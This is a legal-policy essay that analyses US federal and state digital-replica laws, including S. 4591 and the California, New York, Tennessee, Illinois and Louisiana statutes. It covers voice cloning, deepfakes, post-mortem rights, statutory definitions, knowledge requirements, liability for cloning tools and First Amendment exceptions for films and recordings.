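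Voice cloning is hard to place among these cases. A model may learn a singer's voice from hundreds of recordings without reproducing any of them, and it is unclear whether its output is "truly derived" from her performances, as the article requires. A legislature can avoid the question by defining the harm as replacement rather than copying. Ramsey proposed a claim like this against replicas that substitute for living people who normally give such performances, and she expected the Supreme Court to uphold it. According to Sheffner, Illinois's 2024 amendment also covers a replica that replaces or competes with a recording the person would otherwise have made.

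Existing law leaves most of this harm without a remedy. Copyright does not cover voices, and courts have generally held that a performer who agreed to be recorded cannot use publicity law to stop the copyright owner from exploiting the recording. Contracts protect some people, but they do not bind a stranger who uses a voice-cloning tool. The actors' union negotiated replica terms with producers in 2023, and California, Illinois and New York now require replica licenses to describe the intended uses, unless a lawyer or a union with suitable terms represents the performer.

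In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors sued in New York over clones of their voices. The judge let their publicity claims go forward, so they had a possible remedy under older law, without any new replica law.

The ruling is a limited precedent because it came before any trial and did not decide whether Lovo was liable. Lovo was also selling the voices as a product, which fits New York's ban on uses "for the purposes of trade" fairly well. If a film producer had used the same clones to play characters in a drama, the actors might have lost just as much work but would have had a much weaker claim under the old statutes. A law about lost work should cover that use too.

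### Deception of the public

Fraud and misleading advertising have no First Amendment protection, so a law that covers only those uses runs little constitutional risk. It also adds little, because people can already sue over many of them. Federal trademark law lets people sue over false endorsements. The basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar sued General Motors for using his name in a car commercial, mainly because viewers might think he endorsed the car. People can also sue for defamation if a fake damages their reputation, or for fraud if it tricks them out of money.

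The law gives less protection to people who have never sold their fame. A federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed an animal rights advocate's false endorsement claim against Yahoo because she had not marketed her identity and did not say that she meant to. False endorsement also requires a link to goods or services. Suppose someone releases an invented interview in which a retired judge calmly gives reasons she never held for one of her rulings. The interview misleads viewers about history and adds words she never spoke to her record. But the usual claims fit this case poorly, because nobody is selling anything, her reputation may be intact, and no viewer has lost money.

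Post and Rothman count confusion among three injuries to commercial value. They think only confusion can justify restricting public discourse, because people argue better about public matters when they know who is speaking. To keep the restriction narrow, they would require very strong evidence that the speaker seriously or explicitly misled the public about the portrayed person's participation or sponsorship.

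Ramsey also believes that a claim against deceptive impersonation could survive strict scrutiny, and that the law would be safest if it applied only when people take a replica for an authentic recording and rely on it to their detriment. The reliance condition matters because four justices in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) refused to hold that false statements as a class lack First Amendment protection. A state should therefore be ready to show what harm the deception does, beyond the fact that the recording is fake. But the condition would exclude the retired judge unless someone had relied on the interview, so a legislature that wants to protect her has to accept a somewhat higher constitutional risk.

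### Commercial value

The argument that it is unfair for others to profit from a person's fame has much less constitutional force against a film than against a coffee mug, even though it seems equally strong in both cases. A Missouri court made this argument in 1911, when it asked why a person whose peculiar face has value as merchandise should not benefit from it.

Apart from confusion, Post and Rothman find two kinds of injury to commercial value. The first is diminishment, which means overexposing or tarnishing a famous identity. When the talk show host Johnny Carson sued Here's Johnny Portable Toilets, the appeals court ruled for him even though customers were unlikely to think he was involved. The second is unjust enrichment, which occurs when an advertiser uses someone's identity without paying the market price. Ordinary people can claim this too. A federal judge let Facebook users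 sue over advertisements that showed their names to their friends.

Both claims can succeed against advertisements and merchandise, but Post and Rothman consider them unconstitutional against public discourse. Bad reviews lower a star's market value, and biographers and novelists regularly profit from real people without paying them. A singer's wish for a license fee therefore doesn't justify a law that reaches a drama about her. Such a law needs a stronger reason, such as preventing lost work or deception. Older publicity laws already cover advertisements, whether made with a camera or an AI model, so a replica law adds little protection there except in states where the older right is weak.

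### Control and dignity

The right to control one's image is the broadest of the four interests, and it is older than publicity law. In the late 1800s, portable cameras made it easy to photograph strangers. An 1897 New York bill would have made it a crime to publish anyone's portrait without written consent, and California banned unauthorized portraits two years later. The theory was that people who cannot control how their faces are used lose some of their freedom. In 1905, Georgia's highest court compared a man who found his picture in someone else's advertisement to a slave.

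Post and Rothman take the theory seriously but conclude that a general right of control is unconstitutional in public discourse. People can choose what to make public about themselves but not what others then say about it. This is a serious problem for S. 4591, which in substance creates a right of control. Outside its exceptions, the bill lets a person or her heirs forbid a replica without showing that it took work from her, deceived anyone or offended anyone.

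Supporters could answer that a replica, unlike public information, shows something that never happened, and that a person who has appeared on television has not agreed to appear in every scene a computer can invent. But novelists and screenwriters have always invented scenes for real people. A replica differs from a novel because it looks real, and the harm in that is deception if people believe it, or an injury to dignity if the person depicted feels violated.

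Without a threshold, a dignity claim becomes a right of control again. Post and Rothman would limit the claim to uses that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, the standard in most privacy torts. Their historical example is Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose photograph a company used in flour advertisements around 1900. She said that people jeered at her and that the shock confined her to bed. New York's highest court ruled against her, and the decision caused a public outcry.

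Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case of a replica that harms a person's dignity. Ramsey thinks the Supreme Court might find a compelling interest in banning realistic ones even if nobody mistakes them for real footage. In 2002 the Court struck down a federal ban on fake child pornography because it covered material that was neither obscene nor made by exploiting a real child. A deepfake of an identifiable person, by contrast, has a victim. Courts in Illinois, Vermont and Wisconsin have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent.

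The TAKE IT DOWN Act and state deepfake laws now address sexual deepfakes directly, so a general replica law does not have to cover them. If it does, a parody exception that protects a comedian could also protect someone who calls a sexual deepfake a joke. S. 4591 covers them anyway, but withdraws its exceptions for news, documentary and parody when a replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. Victims of other humiliating replicas can sometimes sue for defamation, false light or emotional distress. But the Supreme Court held in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) that even a parody describing a minister's incest with his mother was protected from an emotional distress claim, so drafters have little constitutional room to cover non-sexual humiliation.

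### Whether the dead should have a right

The case for replica laws is weaker when the person depicted has died. Sheffner points out that the dead have no livelihood to protect, so they lack the interest that might justify a law for living performers. He adds that defamation and privacy claims belong to the person concerned, and that American courts have long held that nobody can defame the dead. The sons of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg sued over a book about their parents, who had been executed as spies, and lost on this ground. In Sheffner's view, letting heirs or companies sue over a dead person's dignity would radically change centuries of law.

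Ramsey, who does not represent a studio, reached the same conclusion about work. She told the Senate that a narrowly tailored claim for performers would end at death because "deceased people cannot perform or work". She added that a law meant to protect property might reasonably include a limited post-mortem right. But a property theory relies again on the commercial value argument, which is weak as a reason to restrict films.

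A better argument for heirs is that copyright also outlives its author. Post and Rothman take no side on post-mortem rights in general, but they accept that a limited period might make sense for performances. They would probably make it shorter than copyright's term, which many scholars consider far too long. This argument supports a short right over a performer's work, but not a right over the likeness of a scientist or a politician.

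Legislators have also responded to families who want to protect the image of a dead relative. After relatives of the New Orleans musician Allen Toussaint objected to vendors selling T-shirts and beer koozies with his picture, Louisiana created a right in 2022 that can last up to 50 years after death. The legislature limited that right to commercial uses and gave separate protection against digital replicas only to living performers. This was a sensible compromise because it stopped the merchandise without giving the family a veto over films.

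SAG-AFTRA has supported a longer right by endorsing the 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act, under which the right could last up to 70 years after death. A union could argue that replicas of dead stars compete with its living members for parts. In 2019, for example, producers were planning a film with a digital James Dean. But a post-mortem right mainly determines who gets paid for a replica, and does little to prevent this competition, since the heirs can license the replica.

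The audience's interest in not being deceived is the only one that clearly survives the depicted person's death, because viewers can be misled about a dead president as easily as about a living one. New York's original 2020 law, which included a deception requirement, was partly based on this interest. A clear label protects the public from deception better than a property right does, because the heirs' permission does not make a convincing fake any less misleading about history.

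The right often ends up with companies. Sheffner cites CMG Worldwide, a firm that manages the rights of celebrities and their estates and lists about 270 clients. They include actors such as Bette Davis and John Wayne, as well as Albert Einstein, Amelia Earhart, Rosa Parks and the Black Panther Huey P. Newton. Filmmakers and historians have good reasons to portray these people, and a law about lost acting work would be irrelevant to most of them. Estates sue over such figures. The Martin Luther King, Jr. Center won a ruling in Georgia against a company that sold plastic busts of King. In Alabama, a federal court let Target sell a plaque that honored Parks.

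S. 4591 makes it easier for a company to control a singer's voice after her death than during her life. A living person cannot sell the digital replica right, and a living adult can license it for no more than ten years unless a union agreement covers the license. After the person dies, the heirs can sell the right or license it for longer.

### How long the right lasts

State protection after death lasts from 10 to 100 years, according to *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026), a bulletin on state AI legislation. Lawmakers in several states considered longer terms in 2026, some up to 100 years. The laws most important to films differ widely.

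| Law | Term after death | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | 20 years | Covers only people domiciled in Montana |
| New York | 40 years | Replica right covers performers domiciled in New York at death |
| California | 70 years | Covers replicas in audiovisual works and sound recordings |
| Tennessee | Potentially unlimited | Someone must keep exploiting the right |
| S. 4591 | 10 years, then renewable 5-year periods, up to 70 years in total | Public use in the last two years of each period, and a notice to the Register of Copyrights |

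Under S. 4591, a U.S. Senate bill, a right that nobody uses should lapse after ten years, which makes the bill look moderate beside the others. But a right counts as used if a sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person is readily identifiable is commercially available.

Suppose the bill becomes law and an actress dies in June 2030. Her heirs hold the right until June 2040 without filing anything. To renew it, they need a public use between June 2038 and June 2040, and they must file a notice in the same two years. One of her old films is on a streaming service at the time, which counts as a public use, so filing the notice extends the right to 2045. If the film stays available, the heirs can renew 12 times in total and keep the right until 2100, the full 70 years, without ever licensing a replica or producing anything new.

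The bill does not require that the person performed in the work or that the heirs approved it. A documentary with archive footage of a dead senator is an audiovisual work in which he is identifiable, so if it is still on sale, it appears to count as an "active and authorized public use" of his likeness. The senator's heirs could therefore rely on a filmmaker's earlier documentary to help renew a right that they then use against the filmmaker's next project.

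The renewal notice might limit this, because heirs must swear in it that "the right holder has engaged in" the use, and heirs with no connection to the studio or the filmmaker may hesitate to sign. The bill lets the Register of Copyrights resolve such ambiguities, so the effective length of the right could depend on an agency's rules. Congress should settle the point in the statute.

The right also covers people who died before the bill became law. If someone died at least ten years earlier, the heirs have 90 days from the law's effective date to register, provided there was a qualifying use in the two years before enactment. John Wayne died in 1979, and his films are still on sale, so his heirs could keep the right until 2049, the 70-year limit. James Dean and Albert Einstein both died in 1955, so that limit has already passed for them.

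Some state claims could continue past that limit. S. 4591 would preserve state digital replica claims that existed on January 2, 2025, including Tennessee's. A Tennessee right could outlast the federal one if someone keeps exploiting it.

The bill would create a public directory of renewed rights, which would help filmmakers find out whom to ask for permission. But registration is voluntary during the first ten years, so a filmmaker working on someone who died recently could find nothing in the directory and still need permission.

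Congress could make the renewal rule much narrower by counting only new uses that the right holder had licensed in the previous two years, and not sales of old films and recordings. It could also limit the post-mortem right to people who performed for a living. The estate of a singer with an active licensing business would keep protection, while the right over a long-dead actor would lapse even if his films still sold.

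## Defining the replica and the forbidden act

A replica right affects only works that contain a replica as the law defines one, so a filmmaker whose work falls outside the definition needs no exception or First Amendment defense. The definition is also usually easier to apply than an exception. A lawyer can see at once that a drawing of a singer is not realistic, but she may need days of research to decide whether it counts as satire.

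Illinois legislators narrowed their definition of a digital replica during drafting. An early version of their bill, *HB4875* (2024), defined it as a newly created electronic representation of a person's "identity", which included the person's name and signature. Read literally, that covered a film that showed a senator's name in computer-made titles, so the filmmaker would have needed an exception. The final law, *Public Act 103-0836*, covers only a person's voice, image or likeness, so such a film needs no exception.

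### How close the copy must be

S. 4591 covers a newly created, computer-generated representation that is "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness. The bill doesn't define either phrase. The two requirements exclude a realistic synthetic face that resembles nobody in particular and a recognizable caricature that isn't realistic. The sponsors seem to have loosened the standard, since *Answers to Questions from Senator Tillis for Lisa Ramsey* (Ramsey, 2024) quotes an October 2023 draft that had "nearly indistinguishable" in brackets.

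California's definition is almost the same as the federal one, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025) adopted the same wording for dead performers, replacing the "reasonable observer" test in the state's 2020 law. The change took effect when the governor signed it on December 11, 2025, according to the law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp.

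New York has kept an audience test in another statute, which covers a digital simulation so close to the original that "a layperson would not be able to readily distinguish" the two, as Binker Cosen quotes it in the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts. According to Jennifer Rothman's website, Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, that statute regulates contracts for replicas, so it does not settle who can sue over a film. A drafter could still borrow the test for a law that does. The test is narrower than "highly realistic" because the judge must compare the copy with the original. A slightly metallic cloned voice might strike a judge as highly realistic even if any fan could tell it from the singer's own. The Louisiana Legislature's *Allen Toussaint Legacy Act* (2022) sets an even narrower standard, since the copy must be "indistinguishable" from the real voice or likeness. The risk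 of such strict tests is that a producer could deliberately leave a small flaw in a clone and still take the singer's work.

The final Illinois act's definition requires that a reasonable person believe the replica is the individual's voice, image or likeness "being imitated". Binker Cosen groups Illinois with the states that emphasize realism and confusion, and the legislators probably did intend that emphasis. But someone who recognizes the target of a terrible impression also believes that the target is being imitated, so even a terrible impression could meet the test. Illinois could fix this by deleting "being imitated". The definition also covers representations made with any "other technology", which might include the equipment in an ordinary recording studio.

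The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (ELVIS Act) has the broadest test. It defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the actual voice or a simulation. The simulation does not have to be realistic or made by a computer. The law firm Dickinson Wright warns in *Suspicious Minds* that the act may reach cover bands. A band could answer that nobody attributes its singing to the star, but it would have to make that argument in court.

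The table applies three of these tests to common kinds of work, assuming that the person depicted has not given permission.

| Work | S. 4591 | New York's layperson test | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impressionist sings like a star, without software | Not covered, because no computer generated the voice | Not covered, because it is not a digital simulation | Covered if listeners can readily identify the star |
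| A cartoon of the star | Not covered, unless it uses a realistic clone of her voice | Not covered, with the same caveat | Unclear for the drawing; covered if the voice is identifiable |
| A clone of an actress's voice dubs her film into Spanish | Unclear | Covered if the clone is good enough | Covered |
| Software makes an actor of 70 look 30 in scenes he performed | Probably not covered | Unclear, because the comparison could be with his face now or at 30 | Probably covered |
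| An engineer removes hiss from an old recording | Not covered | Probably not covered, because the voice is authentic | Covered, because the act includes actual voices |

Some drafters have tried to protect impressionists more directly. Louisiana excludes a recording that consists entirely of newly recorded sounds, even if they imitate a performer, and New York did the same until 2025. *Louisiana's Allen Toussaint Legacy Act Heads to Governor's Desk*, from Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, explains that the wording comes from the Copyright Act, which allows sound-alike recordings. But a cloned vocal arguably also consists of new sounds that imitate a voice, so a company that cloned a singer could try to use the exclusion. A better clause would exclude a human performer's imitation unless software altered the performer's voice to match the star's.

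### Altered performances

The dubbing and de-aging cases are hard because the actors did perform. S. 4591 covers a version of a real performance only if someone has "materially altered" its "fundamental character". New York and California have the same rule, and none of the three definitions explains those phrases. The nearest guide is a California law on replica contracts. As the law firm Perkins Coie quotes it, the law refers to uses consistent with "the fundamental character of the photography or soundtrack as recorded or performed". That wording suggests comparing the new version with what the performer originally did.

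On that reading, the size of the change matters less than its effect on the performance. Color correction changes every frame of a film but not the acting, while replacing "yes" with "no" in a confession scene changes one word and arguably the whole performance. De-aging would be lawful if it preserved the actor's words, movements and expressions. If a younger double gives the performance and software adds the older actor's face, those scenes contain a replica of the older actor, because he did not perform in them.

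Dubbing an actress's lines into Spanish with a clone of her voice may or may not count as a material alteration. Her face, timing and emotion are still there, and the Spanish lines mean what the English ones meant. But a computer has generated every word the audience hears, and she could argue that delivery is central to a performance. Her contract will often settle the matter. Where it doesn't, distributors need a clearer rule, because Binker Cosen notes that media producers already use cloned voices to dub their work. Congress could treat an alteration as material only if it changes the substance of what the person said or did, and then decide separately whether an accurate translation in a cloned voice needs consent.

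The suggested rule would also help documentary editors. If a historian misstated a date in an interview, an editor could use a clone of his voice to correct it, but she could not use the clone to make him endorse a theory he rejects.

S. 4591 also excludes sampling, remixing and remastering "authorized by the copyright holder". A documentary maker who uses an old clip under copyright's fair use rule has no such authorization. She should still be safe if she only removes noise, because that creates no new performance. Her position is less certain if she uses software to generate words missing from a damaged tape. Louisiana exempts any act of restoration or preservation without requiring the copyright holder's consent, and New York's old exclusion for remastering did not require it either.

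The exclusion has the opposite problem for singers. A record company that owns a singer's recordings appears free to authorize a remix that changes her performance completely. Limiting the exclusion to remixes that do not generate new vocals would close that gap.

### Which act the law forbids

A law can forbid making a replica, releasing one to the public, using one in place of a performer, or casting one as a fictional character.

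A ban on making replicas restricts the most speech. The October 2023 draft of the NO FAKES Act prohibited the "production" of an unauthorized replica, and California's law on dead personalities covers anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" one in a film or recording, as Sheffner quotes it. A director can break such a rule by making a test scene that she never shows to an audience. S. 4591 drops production and covers public display, distribution, transmission and similar acts, so she can try the scene, discuss it with her editor and delete it. But someone who sends a humiliating fake to one person may not have made it available to the public, so the victim would need another law.

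Tennessee and Illinois also target release to the public. Illinois's 2024 amendment forbids knowingly making available a recording or audiovisual work that contains an unauthorized replica, whether or not the replica replaces anyone's work. The final act does not contain the substitution wording that Sheffner attributes to it. Similar wording appears in a separate Illinois law on performers' contracts, which, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis, concerns replicas used "in place of work the individual would otherwise have performed in person". Because that law governs contracts, it does not help a singer against a stranger who clones her voice.

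Louisiana comes closer to a substitution rule. It defines a "performance" as the use of a replica to substitute for a professional performer in a work the performer did not appear in, and it exempts films and sound recordings unless they contain an unauthorized performance of that kind. Substitution fits the harm to performers well, but it is hard to prove if a court has to decide whether the producer would otherwise have hired the plaintiff, because the producer can always say he would have cut the scene. Ramsey proposes a claim for living people who normally give such performances, which avoids the problem because a singer only has to show that she does this kind of work.

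The fictional-character rule is the easiest to apply. New York's 2020 law and Louisiana's 2022 law could forbid a film that casts a singer's replica as a detective, but they do not forbid a biographical film in which the replica plays the real singer, so the filmmaker does not need a biography exception. However, the rule does not cover streamed songs such as "Heart on My Sleeve", and New York abandoned it in 2025. The state's law now covers a dead performer's replica in any audiovisual work or sound recording, so the maker of a biographical film has to rely on an exception.

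A drafter could combine these approaches by forbidding the public release of a replica that substitutes for a living performer in a song or a fictional role. Most documentaries would fall outside this ban, so they would not need an exception.

### What the defendant must know

Under strict liability, a person is responsible for an unlawful replica regardless of what she knew. Under an actual knowledge rule, she is liable only if she knew the relevant facts. Many laws treat deliberately avoiding the facts as equivalent to knowing them, so a distributor who strongly suspects the truth can't avoid liability by refusing to ask.

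The 2023 federal draft applied strict liability to making replicas and required knowledge for distributing them. Ramsey objected that strict liability would chill lawful expression and innovation. She accepted that most people who make a replica know they are doing so, but noted that an AI model can accidentally produce a near copy of a real person because of the recordings or images in its training data. She wanted liability to require actual and specific knowledge that a particular work contains an unauthorized replica, not just general awareness that some users misuse a service.

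Supporters of strict liability can point out that a person who directly infringes a copyright, patent or trademark is liable even if they didn't know they were infringing, as Ramsey herself acknowledges. An accidental replica may harm a singer as much as a deliberate one. But there is no public register of faces and voices, so a careful filmmaker can't check an invented character against everyone who might sue.

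S. 4591 requires actual knowledge or willful avoidance of that knowledge, except that covered platforms become liable through notices or court orders. New York added a knowledge requirement in 2025. Illinois requires actual knowledge that a work contains an unauthorized replica. California's clause, as Sheffner quotes it, has no knowledge requirement, so it is the closest of these to the rule Ramsey opposed.

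Knowledge requirements protect distributors much better than filmmakers. Under S. 4591, the defendant must know that the material is a digital replica and that the right holder did not authorize it, but need not know that the use is unlawful. A director who recreates a dead politician's speech without permission, sincerely believing that the documentary exception applies, meets this requirement and is liable if she is wrong about the exception. Her good faith would matter mainly to punitive damages, for which a court can consider whether she knew that she was breaking the law. In Tennessee, the defendant need only know that the individual did not authorize the use, and the maker of almost any unauthorized biography knows that.

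A company that is not an online service can also avoid liability under S. 4591 if it removes the material as soon as feasible after learning of the violation. This helps a broadcaster that bought a film without knowing how the producer made it. But it also gives the broadcaster a reason to withdraw a lawful film when an estate's lawyer sends a threatening letter.

### Accidental resemblance

S. 4591 has a separate, narrow defense for accidental copies. The resemblance must be "purely coincidental", and the person must either lack public recognition or have a voice or likeness without commercial value. A disclaimer does not count as evidence of coincidence.

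Suppose a game company generates a face for an invented villain, and the face turns out to match a schoolteacher's. The company isn't liable at first because it doesn't know about the match. After she complains, it can keep the character by proving that the match is a coincidence, since the public has never heard of her. That defense fails if the face matches a well-known actor with a marketable likeness, so the company would have to change the villain, get a license or rely on an exception.

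The rule reflects a reasonable suspicion that a copy of a famous face is rarely an accident, but a court can test that suspicion with evidence, such as the prompts and reference images the company used. The word "purely" is also a problem. If the company's AI model was trained on photographs of the teacher, she could argue that the resemblance was not purely coincidental even though nobody at the company chose to copy her, which is the accident Ramsey described. Congress should define coincidence by what the people making the work intended, and should allow the defense against famous plaintiffs too.

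### Liability for tools

Tennessee makes the supplier of a cloning tool liable, even if she never releases a replica herself, when the tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce the photograph, voice or likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual" and she knows that the person has not authorized it. Lawyers have described the provision broadly. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) called it "squarely targeted" at those responsible for AI models or platforms that let users create AI-generated audio tracks, and Chambers and Partners, in *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), expects it to reach the developers and platforms that supply voice-cloning tools. The final text seems narrower. A downloadable model trained to sing like one star fits it well, but the primary purpose of a service that can clone any voice is not to reproduce a particular individual's.

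S. 4591 also covers products and services aimed at "specifically identified" people. A supplier is liable if she knows, or willfully avoids knowing, that the product meets any one of three conditions:

- Someone designed it primarily to produce unauthorized replicas of those people.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from producing them.
- The supplier, or someone working with her, markets it for that purpose.

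Under the marketing condition, a general voice tool can become unlawful if its maker advertises it as a way to sing like a named star without her consent.

A safe harbor shields suppliers of other tools from direct and secondary liability for replicas that users release. It covers image generators and editing software that documentary makers and satirists use. This is sensible because the same program can make authorized replicas, parodies and fraudulent replicas.

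The safe harbor may be too generous to a cloning service that ignores obvious abuse. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, asks for ten to thirty seconds of audio to generate a clone, according to Binker Cosen. A less careful company might advertise that customers can clone anyone without asking. Because that company has not identified any particular person, a schoolteacher whose pupils clone her voice might have no claim against it under S. 4591, though she could sue the pupils.

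Ramsey would have let her sue a company that actively encouraged users to make unlawful replicas and knew they were doing so. Illinois's final act comes close to this. The legislature dropped a clause on tools that resembled Tennessee's, but kept liability for anyone who "materially contributes to, induces, or otherwise facilitates" a violation after gaining actual knowledge of it. Congress could add a similar inducement rule to S. 4591 without outlawing ordinary editing software.

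## Writing the exceptions: what the states have done

Older publicity statutes exempted whole kinds of work, such as films and books, so a lawyer could read a script and tell the producer whether a scene needed anyone's permission. Legislators who extended the law to replicas in films had to replace that simple rule, and some of the new exceptions are much clearer than others about when a producer needs permission.

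### California's list of permitted uses

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) left the state's old exemption for works about dead celebrities in place but took digital replicas out of it. A filmmaker can still hire an actor to play a dead film star without asking the heirs. If she uses a replica of the star, she needs their consent unless the use fits one of five descriptions:

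- It is in connection with a news, public affairs or sports broadcast or account.
- Its purpose is comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody.
- It portrays the person as himself in a documentary, a history or a biography, which may be partly fictional.
- It is fleeting or incidental.
- It is in an advertisement for a work that fits one of the other descriptions.

A filmmaker loses the documentary exception if she intends to give the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part, and the work gives that impression. Because the clause requires both the intent and the result, a filmmaker without that intent keeps the exception even if some viewers are misled.

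The old exemption depended on the kind of work, while the new exceptions depend on how the filmmaker uses the replica. Suppose a studio makes a romantic comedy in which the ghost of a long-dead film star gives the hero advice. Before 2025 the replica was exempt because it appeared in a film. Now it has to fit one of the listed exceptions. The star appears as himself, but a ghost story is hardly historical or biographical. If the scenes make fun of him, they may be parody. If they are merely affectionate, the studio probably needs his heirs' consent, although it could film the same script with an impressionist without their permission.

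The legislature had a reason to extend protection beyond merchandise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee began its comments on the bill with the 2019 plan to cast James Dean in a new film. A replica of a dead actor in an invented role is used in place of an actor, and none of the listed exceptions covers it unless the film is also satire or comment.

A separate subdivision, outside the list of permitted uses, exempts the use of a voice or likeness in "any political campaign" from the consent requirement. It appears to apply to replicas as well as photographs. If so, a candidate could run an advertisement with a replica of a dead governor without violating this statute, though the state's election laws might still restrict it.

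The minimum damages are $750 for putting a dead celebrity's picture on merchandise and $10,000 for putting a replica in a film or recording. But the losing side pays the winner's legal fees, which gives a documentary maker with a good case some reason to fight. Heirs cannot recover damages for anything that happened before they registered their claim with the Secretary of State, who posts the register online, so filmmakers can check it before they start.

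### New York's change from deception to consent

New York's 2020 law treated an unauthorized replica as a way of deceiving the audience. The New York State Senate's text of S. 8391, the 2025 amendment, shows the deleted wording beside the new. Under the old law, a replica of a dead performer in a fictional role or a live musical performance was unlawful only if the public was likely to think the heirs had authorized it.

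A film producer could remove that risk with a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits and in any related advertisement that included the replica. A studio could therefore cast a dead actor as a detective without paying his heirs, as long as it included the disclaimer. The disclaimer clause expressly covered only audiovisual works, so the promoter of a hologram concert had no equally certain protection and would have had to convince a court that the audience was not misled.

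The 2020 law was easy to defend under the First Amendment because a filmmaker could always comply by adding a label, without cutting a scene. It gave heirs very little, since few people read credits and the studio kept all the money. It also did nothing for anyone who objected to the performance itself.

The 2025 amendment deleted the deception test and the disclaimer clause. A producer now needs the heirs' consent unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover parody, satire, commentary and criticism, works of political or newsworthy value, documentaries, docudramas, and historical or biographical works. They also cover uses that are de minimis (too small to matter) or incidental, portrayals of the performer as "themself", and advertisements for exempt works. News programs and political campaigns have a separate exemption.

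The legislature also narrowed the old exceptions by changing a few words. Since 2020 New York had exempted biographical works, and portrayals of a performer as himself, "regardless of the degree of fictionalization". Both clauses now read "including some degree of fictionalization". The old wording clearly covered a film in which a singer who died at 27 lives to 80 and becomes a senator. Under the new wording, a judge would have to decide how much invention the exception allows, which is close to the question that prolonged Porco's suit against Lifetime.

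### Playing oneself and playing a detective

In films, New York's 2020 law restricted replicas only in fictional roles. The new law restricts them in every role, then exempts portrayals of the performer's own life. Without the heirs' permission, a replica of a dead star may therefore appear as himself in a drama about his marriage, but may not play an invented detective unless the film fits another exception, such as satire.

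The difference is sensible because a drama about the marriage is speech about the star, and nobody can make it without portraying him. The detective story is not about him. The producer wants his face because audiences like it, and she could give the part to someone else. Letting heirs veto the drama would give them control over what people say about a dead man, while a veto over the detective role would control only who appears in a story about somebody else. The rule resembles the relatedness test in *Rogers v. Grimaldi* but gives the producer less room, since *Rogers* would also protect many fictional uses.

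New York's exception for historical works depends on the kind of work, not on the role the replica plays. If a replica of a dead actor plays a general in a film about the Civil War, the producer can argue that the film is a historical work and needs no consent. California avoids this problem by requiring that the person appear as himself.

The exception for performers who appear as themselves has a more serious flaw, because it is not limited to films. A producer who released a new song in a clone of a dead singer's voice and credited it to her could argue that the song represents the singer as herself, since the clone is not playing a fictional character. On that reading, the exception would cancel most of the protection for sound recordings that the legislature had just added. A judge would probably try to avoid this result, perhaps by reading "representation" to mean a portrayal in a story.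 New York could fix the flaw by adding "in an audiovisual work", the phrase Tennessee uses.

The exception for portraying performers as themselves does not cover live musical performances, so a promoter needs consent for a concert in which a hologram of a dead singer performs her hits. This limit is reasonable because the concert comes close to taking a performer's entire act, as the television station did in *Zacchini*. A stage musical about her life is a harder case, because the separate exception for biographical works has no such limit.

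### An old clause that could defeat the new laws

The California and New York statutes both keep an older clause that limits the acts that create liability to uses in products, merchandise, goods or services, or in advertising them. In New York, the clause is subdivision 12 of the current text, as shown in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*. A studio's lawyer is likely to quote it, and could argue that a replica in a film can never create liability. That argument is especially straightforward in California, because the same statute provides that a film is not a product if it is entertainment.

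The argument will probably fail, because judges try not to read a statute in a way that leaves a new amendment with no effect, and California's replica clause applies "notwithstanding" the rule about films. But lawyers already describe New York's law inconsistently. Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Kastelic, in *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images*, call it "directed to commercial use", while Bigman reads the amendment as dropping the commercial requirement for replicas. Bigman's reading fits the amendment much better. Either legislature could end the argument by adding replicas in expressive works to the old clause.

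New York also requires heirs to register before they can sue, and its rule is stricter than California's because heirs have no claim over a use that occurred before they registered. A producer who searches the register and finds nothing can therefore release the film with some confidence.

In both states the new right over films and songs protects only the dead. A living New York singer has to rely on the old statute about advertising and trade. California's statute for living people covers products and advertising, and a pending bill, SB 1111, would define "voice" and "likeness" in that statute to include a digital replica, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That change would not by itself extend the statute to films. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* recorded a 9–0 committee vote for the bill on June 30, 2026, which sent it to the Appropriations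 Committee.

This is backwards because the living performer, who can lose work to a replica, has no claim over a film under either law, but her heirs will have one.

### Tennessee's First Amendment qualifier

The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024), the enacted text of the ELVIS Act, exempts a broad list of uses, but each only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". The list includes news, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. It also includes any representation of a person as himself in an audiovisual work, subject to a false-impression condition like California's. The work does not have to be biographical, so the ghost in the romantic comedy would fit this category.

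The earlier law had no such phrase. It deemed any use in connection with news, public affairs or sports a fair use, according to the text in Justia's *2018 Tennessee Code* (2018). Filmmakers rarely needed an exemption then, because federal courts had confined the statute to advertising and promotion. The Right of Publicity Roadmap, Rothman's guide to state laws, warns that the current statute cannot be read that narrowly.

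The phrase makes the exemption circular, because a state cannot hold someone liable for speech that the First Amendment protects. If a biographical film uses a replica of a dead country singer and the First Amendment protects the film, the producer wins without the exemption. If the First Amendment does not protect the film, the producer fails to meet the exemption's own condition and loses. The legislature could have deleted the whole list of exemptions without changing who wins.

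An ordinary exemption protects a kind of speech whether or not the Constitution requires it, and a producer only has to show that her film is of that kind. In Tennessee, she must also show that the First Amendment protects the use. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that this condition could increase the burden on defendants who claim fair use. Rothman (2024), in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor’s Desk*, expected the scope of the exemptions to "remain unclear for a long time to come".

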